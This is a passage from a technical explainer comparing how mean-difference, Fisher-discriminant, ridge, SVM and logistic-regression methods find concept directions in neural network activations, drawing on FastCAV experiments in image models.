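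A simple remedy is to keep only the diagonal of C and divide each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance. This avoids inverting C but ignores all correlations. In the correlated example, it returns the mean difference unchanged because both variances are 1.

### The regularised discriminant

A more flexible remedy adds a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of C before inverting it:

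w_λ = (C + λI)⁻¹ m,

where I is the identity matrix. This increases the variance along every eigenvector by λ, so none is zero and the inverse always exists. The formula divides the component of m along an eigenvector with variance e by e + λ. When λ is much larger than every e, all the components have nearly the same divisor, so w_λ points along the mean difference. When λ is small and C is invertible, w_λ is close to the Fisher discriminant. In the correlated example, the direction is (1, −0.8 / (1 + λ)):

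| λ | Direction | Angle to the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (1, −0.80) | 39° | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 22° | 0.84 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 4° | 0.77 |
| no upper limit (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 |

Here a larger λ only lowers the AUROC, because the covariance is known exactly. When the covariance is estimated, a larger λ also reduces the influence of estimation errors. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2010), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis, Ridge Regression and Beyond*, compared a discriminant with and without regularisation on images of handwritten digits, using 200 training images of 256 pixels each. The unregularised discriminant classified 43% of the test images correctly, and the regularised one 82%. Their task had ten classes instead of two, but the estimation problem is the same.

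A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations, so Sadeghi and Becker express it as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension. This average is about 0.01 in a LLaMA language model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma one. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to an isotropic covariance with the same total variance. Sadeghi and Becker vary λ to examine whether probing and steering work best with the same direction. An analyst who only wants to detect a concept can choose λ by testing several values on examples that weren't used in the estimate.

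The regularised discriminant has a closed-form solution but needs much more computation and memory than an average. For the ResNet50 layer, C alone would take about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Zhang and colleagues avoid inverting a d × d matrix by using an identity that requires only an n × n inverse, here 120 × 120. Computing the dot products between all pairs of examples still takes about n² × d operations, the same order as solving the support vector machine's problem exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues found FastCAV faster and more accurate than the full Fisher discriminant in several image models.

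### What happens as λ approaches zero

With fewer examples than dimensions, there is no Fisher discriminant for w_λ to approach as λ shrinks. The vector m is the sum of a part in the space spanned by the within-class deviations and a part, m⊥, at right angles to that space. The formula divides each component of the first part by e + λ, where e is positive, and divides m⊥ by λ alone. If m⊥ isn't zero, it dominates as λ approaches zero, and the direction of w_λ approaches that of m⊥.

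This limit separates the training examples perfectly. Because m⊥ is at right angles to every deviation from the set averages, all the striped training photographs get the same score, and all the random ones get another. Among the directions that give each set a single score, this one puts the two scores furthest apart, and statisticians call it the maximal data piling direction. New photographs from the same set will get different scores, because they vary in dimensions that the training photographs did not cover.

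A common workaround uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and ignores all other dimensions. Applied to C, it keeps only the part of m that disappears from the regularised direction as λ approaches zero. Suppose the variance is 4 along the horizontal axis and 0 along the vertical one, and the mean difference is (3, 1). The regularised direction then approaches (0, 1), while the pseudoinverse gives (0.75, 0). Jung shows that the two results are at right angles whenever m⊥ is not zero. The result also depends on the choice of covariance. The pseudoinverse of the total covariance, which measures deviations from the combined mean of both sets, gives the maximal data piling direction instead.

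Jung compared several methods on simulated data with 50 training examples per class and 800 features, ten of which had means that differed between the classes. When all features had a correlation of 0.5, the pseudoinverse version misclassified 20% of new examples. One of the regularised versions, tuned on the training data, misclassified 0.5%, and a method that selects features but ignores their correlations did no better than guessing. When the features were uncorrelated, the three methods misclassified 40%, 25% and 10% respectively. Modelling correlations greatly reduces errors when the correlations are strong, but it adds estimation error when the features are uncorrelated.

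Jung's family also extends beyond the mean difference to the first principal component of all the activations. The Fisher criterion penalises variance along a direction, the mean difference does not depend on it, and principal component analysis maximises it.

### Ridge regression gives the same family

Ridge regression predicts a label from an activation and penalises long weight vectors. With t = 1 for concept examples and t = 0 for comparison examples, it chooses w and b to minimise

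(1/n) Σ (tᵢ − w · aᵢ − b)² + λ × (squared length of w).

Unlike the hinge and logistic losses, the squared loss leads to a system of linear equations, so the solution has a formula. After solving for b, the weights satisfy

(C_total + λI) w = Cov(a, t),

where C_total is the total covariance. The derivation of Pattern-CAV showed that Cov(a, t) = q m, with q = n_c n_r / n². The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus the contribution of the gap between the means, C + q m mᵀ. Substituting both and moving the gap term to the right gives

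(C + λI) w = q (1 − m · w) m.

At the solution, the right-hand side is a positive multiple of m, so w points along (C + λI)⁻¹m, the regularised discriminant with the same λ. This holds for sets of any size. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for any number of classes. When λ = 0 and C is invertible, ordinary least squares gives the Fisher discriminant.

Pattern-CAV runs the regression in the opposite direction, so it needs no covariance inverse.

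Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, connect ridge regression to FastCAV and Pattern-CAV in a different way. Their version has no offset b and does not centre the activations. With labels +1 and −1 and a large λ, its weights approach a multiple of

n_c μ_c − n_r μ_r.

For sets of equal size, the direction found by ridge regression approaches that of the mean difference as λ grows, and therefore also the directions found by FastCAV and Pattern-CAV. In experiments on simulated data, the error rate of ridge regression approached that of FastCAV and Pattern-CAV as λ grew.

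Schnoor and colleagues consider equal sizes a mild restriction because comparison examples are easy to obtain. Without an offset, however, the sizes need to be equal. Suppose the means were still (7, 4) and (1, 1), as in the six-photograph example, but there were 50 concept examples and 500 comparison examples. The expression above would be (−150, −300), which has a cosine similarity of −0.8 with the mean difference and so points largely away from the concept. Including the offset removes this problem. Schnoor and colleagues also suggest that λ = √n is large enough for the approximation, but whether it is depends on the scale of the activations. For 120 examples, √n is about 11, which is large compared with the variances in the LLaMA model above but negligible compared with those in the Gemma model.

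### Normalising paired differences

SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences) adjusts the lengths of paired differences instead of inverting a covariance. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, developed it for language models. They scale each paired difference δᵢ to length 1 and add up the results:

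w = Σ δᵢ / ‖δᵢ‖.

They derive this formula from a statistical model in which the scaled differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, an analogue of the Gaussian for directions. Its density at a unit vector x is proportional to e^(κ v · x), where v is the concept direction and κ > 0 measures how tightly the differences cluster around it. The log-likelihood of the observed differences xᵢ is κ v · Σxᵢ plus a term that does not depend on v, so it is largest when v points in the same direction as Σxᵢ.

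If all the differences have the same length, SAND gives the mean difference. Otherwise, it prevents long differences from dominating. For the differences (1, 0) and (0, 10), the average points along (1, 10), which is almost vertical, while the SAND direction is (1, 1). This helps if the long difference comes from an odd pair of prompts, but hurts if length reflects how strongly a pair expresses the concept.

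A second version of SAND measures the length of each difference after a whitening transformation, based on the covariance of the vectors that the model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary. This differs from the Fisher discriminant because the covariance comes from the vocabulary rather than from activations in the two sets, and it affects only the weight of each pair. Both versions of SAND are therefore sums of the original differences with positive weights. Most of the computation in the second version is one multiplication of the vocabulary matrix by the matrix of differences.

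In LLaMA-2 models, Nguyen and Leng found that both versions gave directions close to the mean difference, especially from the middle layers onwards. The first principal component was much further from it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, replacing the principal component in LAT with SAND raised average accuracy across three model sizes from 60.7% to 62.3%. They also tried to change "king" to "queen" or to its capitalised form by adding the directions to activations. SAND moved the model's predictions as intended, while the principal component moved them the opposite way, possibly because its sign is arbitrary. These tests do not show that SAND improves on the plain mean difference, since they compare it with the principal component.

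## Under what conditions does a trained classifier find the same direction?

Support vector machines and logistic regression have no general formula for their weights, but the direction they approach is known exactly in several limiting cases. Depending on the case, it is the mean difference, the Fisher discriminant or the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two sets of training examples.

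### Two weighted averages

Both classifiers subtract a weighted average of the comparison activations from a weighted average of the concept activations. For logistic regression, let tᵢ be 1 for a concept example and 0 for a comparison example, and let pᵢ be the classifier's probability that example i shows the concept. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the derivatives with respect to w and b are zero, which gives

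w = (1 / 2αn) Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ) aᵢ and Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

Each example's weight is the error in its predicted probability. The errors are positive for concept examples and negative for comparison examples, and the second equation makes the two totals equal in size.

A support vector machine has the same structure. Carmichael and Marron write its objective as ½ × (squared length of w) + K × (total hinge loss), where K is the cost parameter. In the earlier notation, K = 1/(2αn), so a small K means a strong penalty. Each example's weight lies between 0 and K, and the weights again add up to the same total in both sets.

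A trained direction therefore equals the mean difference whenever all the examples within each set have the same weight and the offset b is not penalised. Some programs penalise b along with w, and others omit b. In both cases, the total weights of the two sets can differ. If the sets are also unequal in size, a strongly penalised fit approaches n_c μ_c − n_r μ_r, which can point away from the concept, as it did for ridge regression without an offset.

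### A strong penalty or an early stop

No error exceeds 1, so the formula for w shows that its length is at most the length of the longest activation divided by 2α. As α grows, w shrinks towards zero, and every example's score approaches b. All the probabilities then become equal, and because the errors must sum to zero, the common value is n_c/n. The error is n_r/n for each concept example and −n_c/n for each comparison example. Substituting these gives

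w ≈ (q / 2α) (μ_c − μ_r), with q = n_c n_r / n².

Heavily penalised logistic regression thus tends to the mean difference for sets of any size.

A more precise approximation shows how strong the penalty has to be. If the scores differ only slightly, each probability is n_c/n plus q times the difference between the example's score and the average score. Using this in the equation for w gives

(C_total + (2α/q) I) w ≈ m,

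which is the equation for ridge regression with λ = 2α/q. A strong penalty therefore produces nearly the regularised discriminant, and relaxing it at first turns the direction from the mean difference towards the Fisher discriminant. The approximation fails once the scores differ by an amount comparable with 1.

Whether a given penalty is strong depends on the scale of the activations. The default in scikit-learn's logistic regression corresponds to α = 1/(2n), so 60 concept and 60 comparison examples give λ ≈ 0.03. This λ is about three times the average variance per dimension in the LLaMA model that Sadeghi and Becker studied, but less than a hundred-thousandth of the average in the Gemma model they studied.

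Stopping the training early has a similar effect. Suppose gradient descent starts from w = 0 and b = 0, where every probability is ½. The first step, with learning rate η, gives

w = (η / 2n) (n_c μ_c − n_r μ_r).

If the data are first centred by subtracting the global mean from every activation, μ_c becomes (n_r/n) m and μ_r becomes −(n_c/n) m. The first step is then ηq m, a multiple of the mean difference. Centring is unnecessary when the two sets are the same size. The hinge loss gives the same direction, because when the weights are zero every example lies inside the margin and counts equally. Later steps give more weight to examples the classifier still gets wrong or barely gets right, and the direction moves away from the mean difference.

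With sets of equal size, a support vector machine reaches the mean difference exactly, at a finite penalty. Let D be the largest distance between any concept example and any comparison example. The equal totals imply that w is no longer than n_c K D, so a small K makes the band, whose width is 2 divided by the length of w, wider than D. The two sets then cannot both have an example on or beyond their own edge of the band, since those two examples would be more than D apart. At least one set therefore lies entirely on the wrong side of its edge, and all its examples have the maximum weight K. Because the totals must match and no weight can exceed K, every example in the other set has weight K too. Carmichael and Marron prove that this happens for every dataset when

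K < 2 / (n_max D²),

where n_max is the size of the larger set.

With unequal sets, every example in the smaller set still has weight K, but the larger set spreads the same total over more examples. They call the result a cropped mean difference. In the six-photograph example, the threshold is 1/180. Below it, both striped photographs have full weight, and so do the random photographs at (4, 1) and (0, 3), which score highest along the resulting direction. The other two random photographs have weight zero. The direction is (7, 4) − (2, 2) = (5, 2), about 5 degrees from the mean difference.

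A very small K also gives a poor threshold between "present" and "absent". If the sets are unequal and K is below half the value above, the classifier assigns every training example to the larger set. This lowers accuracy but not AUROC. Carmichael and Marron simulated 200 datasets in 100 dimensions, each with 51 points in one class and 50 in the other. The classes had equal spread in all directions and their means differed in only one coordinate, so the true mean difference was the best possible direction. A support vector machine with K chosen by cross-validation misclassified 25.95% of new points, compared with 23.95% for the mean difference. Changing only how the threshold was set reduced the support vector machine's error to 24.80%, so the threshold accounted for more than half of the gap.

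The penalty is usually much weaker than this result requires. For example, with 60 examples per set and the most distant pair of activations 50 apart, K would have to be below about 0.000013, but common software uses K = 1 by default. The strong-penalty result is therefore unlikely to explain any agreement between the two directions at default settings.

### A weak penalty on separable data

At the opposite extreme, the hard-margin support vector machine finds the hyperplane with the widest band that contains no training examples. Its direction joins the two nearest points of the sets' convex hulls (a set's convex hull contains every weighted average of its examples). Carmichael and Marron show that an ordinary support vector machine gives this solution once K exceeds 2/G², where G is the distance between the hulls. If G were 10, the default K = 1 would be 50 times this threshold.

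In the six-photograph example, the nearest points are (7, 4), halfway between the striped photographs, and the random photograph at (4, 1). Their difference is (3, 3), so the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1). The striped photographs both score 11 along it, and the random ones score 5, 3, −1 and 1. Of the random photographs, only the one at (4, 1) affects the direction. As K rises from 1/180 to 1/9, the fitted direction turns from (5, 2) to (1, 1).

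As its penalty shrinks to zero, logistic regression approaches the same direction. On separable data, a weak penalty allows w to become long. If the scores are c times the scores from some fixed w, with c large, an example with y · s = c × g has a loss of about e^(−cg), so the examples with the smallest g dominate the total. At c = 10, an example with g = 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one with g = 2. For a given length of w, minimizing the loss therefore means making the smallest g as large as possible, which is the maximum-margin problem.

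Gradient descent without any penalty also converges to the maximum-margin direction. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) attributes this result to earlier work by Soudry and coauthors and by Ji and Telgarsky. Convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−c), so c grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps and reaches about 14 after a million. A logistic classifier trained from zero on centred data therefore starts along the mean difference and moves toward the maximum-margin direction, and its final direction depends on when training stops.

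When there are at least n − 1 dimensions and the examples have no special alignment, the maximum-margin direction can equal the mean difference only if all the concept examples have one score along the mean difference and all the comparison examples have another. This is because each direction between the two hulls then corresponds to only one set of weights, apart from a common factor. The mean difference gives every example a positive weight, so if the two directions are equal, every example is a support vector on the edge of the band. Carmichael and Marron prove that the condition on the scores is also sufficient. It holds exactly when the mean difference and the maximum-margin direction both equal the maximal data piling direction, which gives each training set a single score.

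An analyst can check this with one dot product per training example. Real photographs will almost never have identical scores, so the estimated direction is unlikely to match that of a hard-margin support vector machine exactly. It is more useful to measure the angle between the two directions.

### Large samples from two Gaussians

Penalties matter less when examples greatly outnumber dimensions. If both sets come from Gaussian distributions with the same covariance C and means that differ by m, the log odds that an activation a shows the concept are mᵀC⁻¹a plus a constant. Logistic regression models these log odds as w · a + b, which is correct here with w = C⁻¹m, the Fisher discriminant. As both sets grow and the number of dimensions stays fixed, the unpenalised estimate of w converges to this vector.

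A symmetry argument extends the result to the hinge loss. Rescaling the activations by C^(−1/2) makes both sets scatter equally in all directions. The distributions are then symmetric about the line through the two means, so reversing the part of a weight vector perpendicular to that line doesn't change its expected loss. Both loss functions are convex in the weights, so averaging the original and reversed vectors gives a vector along the line whose expected loss is no higher. Converting back to the original coordinates gives C⁻¹m.

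If the spread is equal in all directions to begin with, no rescaling is needed, and the penalty also treats the two vectors alike. With unlimited data, logistic regression and the support vector machine then find the direction of the mean difference for any penalty that leaves w nonzero. For other covariances, the unpenalised direction equals that of the mean difference only if m is an eigenvector of C. In the earlier two-coordinate example with a correlation of 0.8, both classifiers would find (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from the mean difference. Collecting more examples would make this disagreement clearer but would not reduce it.

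We can infer little from these results about a typical CAV, which is fitted to far fewer examples than it has dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker note that when such data are separable, a logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin direction as its penalty goes to zero, even if the underlying distributions are Gaussian. When the two classes' covariances differ, the log odds are no longer linear, and the limit of logistic regression need not be the Fisher discriminant.

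### Unlimited comparison examples

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, derived the limit of unpenalised logistic regression as the comparison set grows and the concept set stays fixed.

As the number of comparison examples N grows, the offset b falls roughly as −log N, because concept examples become ever rarer. Every probability pᵢ approaches zero. A concept example's error, 1 − pᵢ, approaches 1, so all concept examples end up with equal weight. For a comparison example, pᵢ is approximately e^b × e^(w · a), so its weight is proportional to e^(w · a). Without a penalty, the two weighted averages have to be equal, which gives

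μ_c = E[a e^(w · a)] / E[e^(w · a)],

where E is the average over the distribution of comparison activations. The limiting w is the vector for which this exponential reweighting moves the mean of the comparison distribution to the mean of the concept set. The individual concept examples matter only through their average.

If the comparison activations are Gaussian with mean μ_r and covariance C_r, the reweighted density is proportional to

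exp(−½ (a − μ_r)ᵀC_r⁻¹(a − μ_r) + w · a).

Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean μ_r + C_r w. Setting its mean equal to μ_c gives

w = C_r⁻¹ (μ_c − μ_r).

The concept set need not be Gaussian or have the same covariance as the comparison set. The Fisher discriminant has the same limit, because a very large comparison set almost entirely determines the pooled covariance. Enlarging the comparison set therefore makes the classifier's direction approach that of the mean difference only if m is an eigenvector of C_r.

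Owen checked the formula with a single concept example at 1 and comparison examples spread over a standard normal distribution. The formula predicts a coefficient of 1 in this case, and the fitted coefficient was 1.57 with 10 comparison examples, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000. In a dataset of 29,812 chemical compounds with six measurements each, 608 were active. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average changed each of the six coefficients by at most about a fifth of its standard error, although it changed the offset greatly.

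The limit requires a comparison distribution without very heavy tails. In Owen's example, the coefficient shrinks to zero with a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are far more common than a Gaussian's. The comparison distribution must also surround the concept mean, so that a nonzero share of it lies beyond that mean in every direction. When Owen used comparison examples between 0 and 1 and a concept mean of 1.25, the coefficient kept growing, because no weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 can equal 1.25.

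Wenkmann and Garreau apply this setting to CAVs from penalised logistic regression. They argue that random images generally surround the concept mean, and that the tail condition holds because network activations are usually bounded. But their experiments use between 10 and 300 random examples, and a sample with fewer examples than dimensions cannot surround a point. In that case, the penalty keeps the solution finite.

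The way a program scales its penalty also affects the limit. Suppose it adds ½c × (squared length of w) to the total loss, with c fixed. The n_c concept examples then balance the penalty however large N becomes, and repeating the Gaussian derivation gives

w = (C_r + (c/n_c) I)⁻¹ m,

a regularised discriminant. If the program instead adds a fixed penalty to the average loss, the effective c grows with N, and the direction tends to the mean difference. In scikit-learn, the standard logistic regression penalises the total loss, while the stochastic gradient routine penalises the average. The two can therefore approach different directions on the same growing dataset.

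### Many more dimensions than examples

When dimensions greatly outnumber examples, most examples can become support vectors, even if the penalty is weak. The reason is easiest to see without an offset, the case that Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) analysed in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*.

Consider the shortest w that gives every concept example a score of exactly 1 and every comparison example a score of exactly −1. It is a weighted sum Σ βⱼaⱼ whose coefficients satisfy

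βᵢ (aᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} βⱼ (aⱼ · aᵢ) = yᵢ

for every example i. Hsu and colleagues prove that all the examples are support vectors exactly when each βᵢ has the same sign as its label yᵢ. In that case, this w is also the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine.

Suppose the coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In 100,352 dimensions, aᵢ · aᵢ is about 100,352, while the dot product of two different activations is typically about 317 in absolute value, the square root of 100,352. With 120 examples, the other 119 terms have mixed signs and add up to about 3% of the aᵢ · aᵢ term, so every βᵢ is close to yᵢ/100,352. All the examples are therefore support vectors with nearly equal weights, and if the two sets are the same size, w points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference.

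With fewer dimensions, the weights vary more. Their typical relative variation is √(n/d), and the largest of n such variations is about √(2 ln n) times as big. The smallest weight reaches zero when the product of these two numbers is 1, at

d ≈ 2n ln n.

For 120 examples, this is about 1,150 dimensions. The rough calculation agrees with the sharp transition that Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) established for Gaussian features in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*. An earlier guarantee by Muthukumar and colleagues required about 5,900 dimensions for the same number of examples.

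Even in this favourable setting, the directions from the support vector machine and the mean difference can differ when every example is a support vector. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the cosine similarity between the two directions is about √(1 − n/d) for large n and d. It is 0.95 at 1,150 dimensions, about where all the examples become support vectors, and 0.999 at 100,352 dimensions.

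Real activations do not have independent coordinates with equal variance, so the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide. Hsu and colleagues instead use two effective dimensions, both based on the variances along the eigenvectors of the covariance. The first is the total variance divided by the largest variance, and it must be much larger than n ln n, where n is the number of examples. The second is the squared total divided by the sum of the squared variances, and it must be much larger than n. If a single direction carried 1% of the variance in a layer with 100,352 dimensions, the first effective dimension would be at most 100. For 120 examples, n ln n is about 575, so their guarantee would not apply.

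Two cases illustrate the difference, each with 32 training points and the same number of features, more than 32,000. When the two effective dimensions were about 22 and 108, all 32 points were support vectors. When both were between 2 and 4, only 18 were.

With an offset and two different class means, the relevant geometry is one that the statisticians Hall, Marron and Neeman described in 2005. In enough dimensions with suitably weak dependence, the deviations of a few examples from their true class mean have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another. Let ν_c and ν_r be the true means, and suppose the deviations are exactly orthogonal to one another and to ν_c − ν_r, with length r_c in the concept set and r_r in the comparison set. For weights gᵢ and hⱼ that each add up to 1, the squared distance between the two weighted averages is

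‖ν_c − ν_r‖² + r_c² Σ gᵢ² + r_r² Σ hⱼ².

The hard-margin SVM minimises this distance. When weights have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, so the solution is gᵢ = 1/n_c and hⱼ = 1/n_r, which gives exactly the mean difference. This holds even if the two sets differ in size or in the length of their deviations. The same is true of logistic regression with a free offset and any positive penalty, because swapping two examples from the same set leaves all the distances unchanged, so the two must have equal weights.

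The deviations have to be measured from the true means, because deviations from the sample mean add up to zero and so cannot all be at right angles to each other.

In this geometry, the two directions can agree closely even when both are inaccurate. With 60 examples per set, 100,352 dimensions of variance 1 and true means 20 apart, the random error in the estimated mean difference has a length of about 58. The estimate's cosine similarity with the true difference is therefore only about 0.33. The support vector machine gives nearly the same vector, with nearly the same error.

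### FastCAV's equivalence argument

Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that FastCAV and a linear support vector machine find identical directions in high-dimensional activation spaces. They describe their assumptions as strong and present the argument as an intuition for FastCAV's good results. It runs as follows:

1. If both sets are Gaussian and equally large, FastCAV's expected direction is the difference between the class means.
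2. If the within-class covariance is isotropic, this is also the direction of the Fisher discriminant.
3. The support vector machine gives the same direction as the Fisher discriminant computed from the support vectors alone.
4. When dimensions greatly outnumber examples, the support vectors probably include many of the examples.

FastCAV always gives the mean difference, which has the same direction as the Fisher discriminant if C is the true covariance and is isotropic. A covariance estimated from fewer examples than dimensions cannot be isotropic, because it has zero variance in some directions.

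The claim about support vectors comes from *On the Relationship Between the Support Vector Machine for Classification...* (Shashua, 1999), which describes the machine as a way to make Fisher's discriminant depend on fewer examples. In a hard-margin machine, all the support vectors of one set lie on the same edge of the band, so they have the same score. Their variance along w is therefore zero, and Fisher's ratio for the support vectors is infinite.

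This also means that the support vectors' covariance matrix never has an inverse, even when examples outnumber dimensions, so the formula C⁻¹m cannot apply to them as it stands. Many other directions can also have an infinite ratio. Carmichael and Marron identify the hard-margin direction among these as the maximal data piling direction of its support vectors. An isotropic covariance would have the same positive variance in every direction, including w, so the premise of equal spread and the step from Fisher's discriminant to the support vector machine cannot both hold for the same covariance matrix.

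Without equal spread, a high share of support vectors does not guarantee that the maximum-margin direction matches the mean difference. Suppose there is one comparison example at (0, 0) and two concept examples at (2, 9) and (2, −1). The nearest point to (0, 0) on the line between the concept examples is (2, 0), so the maximum-margin direction is horizontal. All three examples are support vectors, but the mean difference is (2, 4), about 63 degrees away. The support vector machine gives the example at (2, −1) nine times the weight of the one at (2, 9), while the mean difference weights them equally.

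More generally, if every example is a support vector, the hard-margin support vector machine gives the maximal data piling direction of the full training set. This is the direction of m⊥, the part of the mean difference m that is orthogonal to all deviations from the sample means. Its cosine similarity with m is the length of m⊥ divided by the length of m. This ratio is close to 1 only if the training scores vary little within each set in the relevant directions, and the share of support vectors does not measure that variation.

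Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the share for 40 concepts in seven image models, using 50 concept images and 50 random images at the layer before the final one:

| Model | Dimensions | Concept images that are support vectors | Random images that are support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 77% | 98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 151,296 | 73% | 79% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 196,608 | 52% | 90% |
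| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 328,960 | 88% | 89% |
| EVA-G/14 | 812,416 | 79% | 91% |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 88% | 99.7% |
| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 78% | 98% |

Between 12% and 48% of the concept images are not support vectors and so have no influence on the direction. If the coordinates were independent with equal variance, 100 examples would almost certainly all be support vectors in any of these spaces. The share of support vectors also does not rise steadily with the number of dimensions, which suggests that variances and correlations matter more than that number. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest that concept images have lower shares because their activations are more compact. A strong penalty can also produce a high share, because it places most examples inside the band whatever the dimension.

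Their accuracy results are further evidence against treating the support vector machine as a Fisher discriminant. If it were simply a Fisher discriminant with a few examples removed, large differences in accuracy between the two would be surprising. In RegNetY, the support vector machine averaged 0.98 and FastCAV 0.97, but the full Fisher discriminant only 0.63. In ResNet50, the figures were 0.87, 0.89 and 0.72. However, the discriminant was the most accurate of the three in ViT-B/16, at 0.89, and its results depend on how the software handles the missing inverse.

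The conclusion is still approximately right when the true covariance is isotropic and dimensions greatly outnumber examples, because the deviations are then nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length. This geometry makes the weights nearly equal and also produces the high share of support vectors. For real activations, equality is still an approximation, and its accuracy has to be measured.

The table below lists the limits for classifiers with an unpenalised offset.

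| Condition | Classifier | Limiting direction | When it equals the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong penalty on w | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Always |
| Small K, equal sets | Support vector machine | Mean difference, exactly | Always |
| Small K, unequal sets | Support vector machine | Cropped mean difference | Only if the weighted average of the larger set gives the same direction as its plain average |
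| One gradient step from zero on centred data | Either | Mean difference | Always |
| Very weak penalty, separable data | Either | Maximum margin | With at least n − 1 dimensions and no special alignment, only if each training set has a single score along m |
| Unlimited examples of both kinds, Gaussians with shared covariance, no penalty | Either | Fisher discriminant, C⁻¹m | Only if m is an eigenvector of C |
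| Unlimited Gaussian comparison examples, fixed concept set, no penalty | Logistic regression | C_r⁻¹m | Only if m is an eigenvector of C_r |
| Deviations from the true means orthogonal to one another and to the difference between those means, and equally long within each set | Either, with a positive penalty for logistic regression | Mean difference | Always |
| All examples are support vectors, hard margin | Support vector machine | Maximal data piling direction | Only if each training set has a single score along m |

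## How closely do the two kinds of direction agree in image models?

In eight image classifiers, the mean difference and a linear support vector machine gave similar but not identical directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 when averaged over layers, and from 0.68 to 0.89 at the pre-final layer, the last one before the class scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues reported these figures when they tested FastCAV as a replacement for the default classifier. FastCAV always points along the mean difference, so their results apply to that estimator whatever it is called.

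### The experiment

Four of the networks are convolutional, and four are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. The concepts are textures such as "striped" and "polka-dotted" from Broden, a labelled image collection with 120 pictures of each texture. For each concept, Schmalwasser and colleagues drew 60 of these pictures once and compared them with each of 30 random sets of 60 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. They measured accuracy on pictures they had not used to compute the directions. They fitted the support vector machine by stochastic gradient descent, as the original CAV software does.

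FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than the support vector machine, and up to 63.6 times faster. Those ratios are consistent with the times at the pre-final layer. The average times over all layers imply a larger speedup in some networks, including more than 100 times in ResNet50. For RegNetY, the comparison includes only the pre-final layer because the support vector machine exceeded a four-day limit before finishing all the layers.

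The mean difference was faster to compute, with little loss of accuracy. Averaged over layers, it was one or two percentage points more accurate in six networks and three points less accurate in ConvNeXt-XXL. The table gives results at the pre-final layer, except for the last column, which gives the cosine averaged over layers. The angle is the arccosine of that average.

| Model | Dimensions | Accuracy, mean difference | Accuracy, support vector machine | Cosine | Angle | Cosine averaged over layers |
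|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 35° | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 39° | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 196,608 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 35° | 0.81 |
| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 48° | no result |
| ViT-B/16 | 151,296 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 31° | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 328,960 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 27° | 0.86 |
| EVA-G/14 | 812,416 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 32° | 0.89 |
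| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 42° | 0.84 |

In a separate test on three of the networks, accuracy stayed high with more than 60 images per set, the minimum that Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend. Using more random sets made the results less variable but left the average accuracy about the same.

### What a cosine of 0.8 means

The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.001 at RegNetY's pre-final layer. Even the lowest cosine in the table is therefore almost 700 standard deviations above chance.

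Chance is too easy a standard, though, because the two directions aren't independent. Both are weighted sums of the same 120 activations, with matching signs. In high dimensions, this alone can produce a cosine close to 1, even when the labels are unrelated to the activations.

A more informative measure is how much of one vector the other leaves out. If a vector of length 1 has a cosine of c with the mean difference, its part along the mean difference has length c, and its part at right angles has length √(1 − c²). For c = 0.84, the part at right angles has length 0.54. In RegNetY it has length 0.74, so more of the support vector machine's direction lies at right angles to the mean difference than along it.

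Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.84 with the mean difference could have a cosine as low as 0.41 with each other. If the parts of the two vectors that don't lie along the mean difference were unrelated, their cosine would be about 0.71.

For comparison, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained logistic classifiers for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet50, with 50 images in each set. For each object, they then trained a second classifier whose concept set held only images that the first had wrongly accepted as containing the object. Although the second classifier never saw the object, its direction had an average cosine of 0.62 with the original direction, and it recognised the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. The highest cosine between classifiers for different objects was 0.54, for "countertop" and "toilet".

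The layers and concepts differ from those in the FastCAV experiments, so these values are only a rough guide. They suggest that a cosine of 0.89 is close agreement, but 0.68 is not far above what a classifier can reach by learning an object's surroundings instead of the object.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also directly compared the mean difference with logistic regression. The two directions were almost identical with 10 training examples but clearly different with 50. This fits the theory, in which a classifier weights its examples nearly equally when there are far more dimensions than examples.

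### More dimensions did not bring closer agreement

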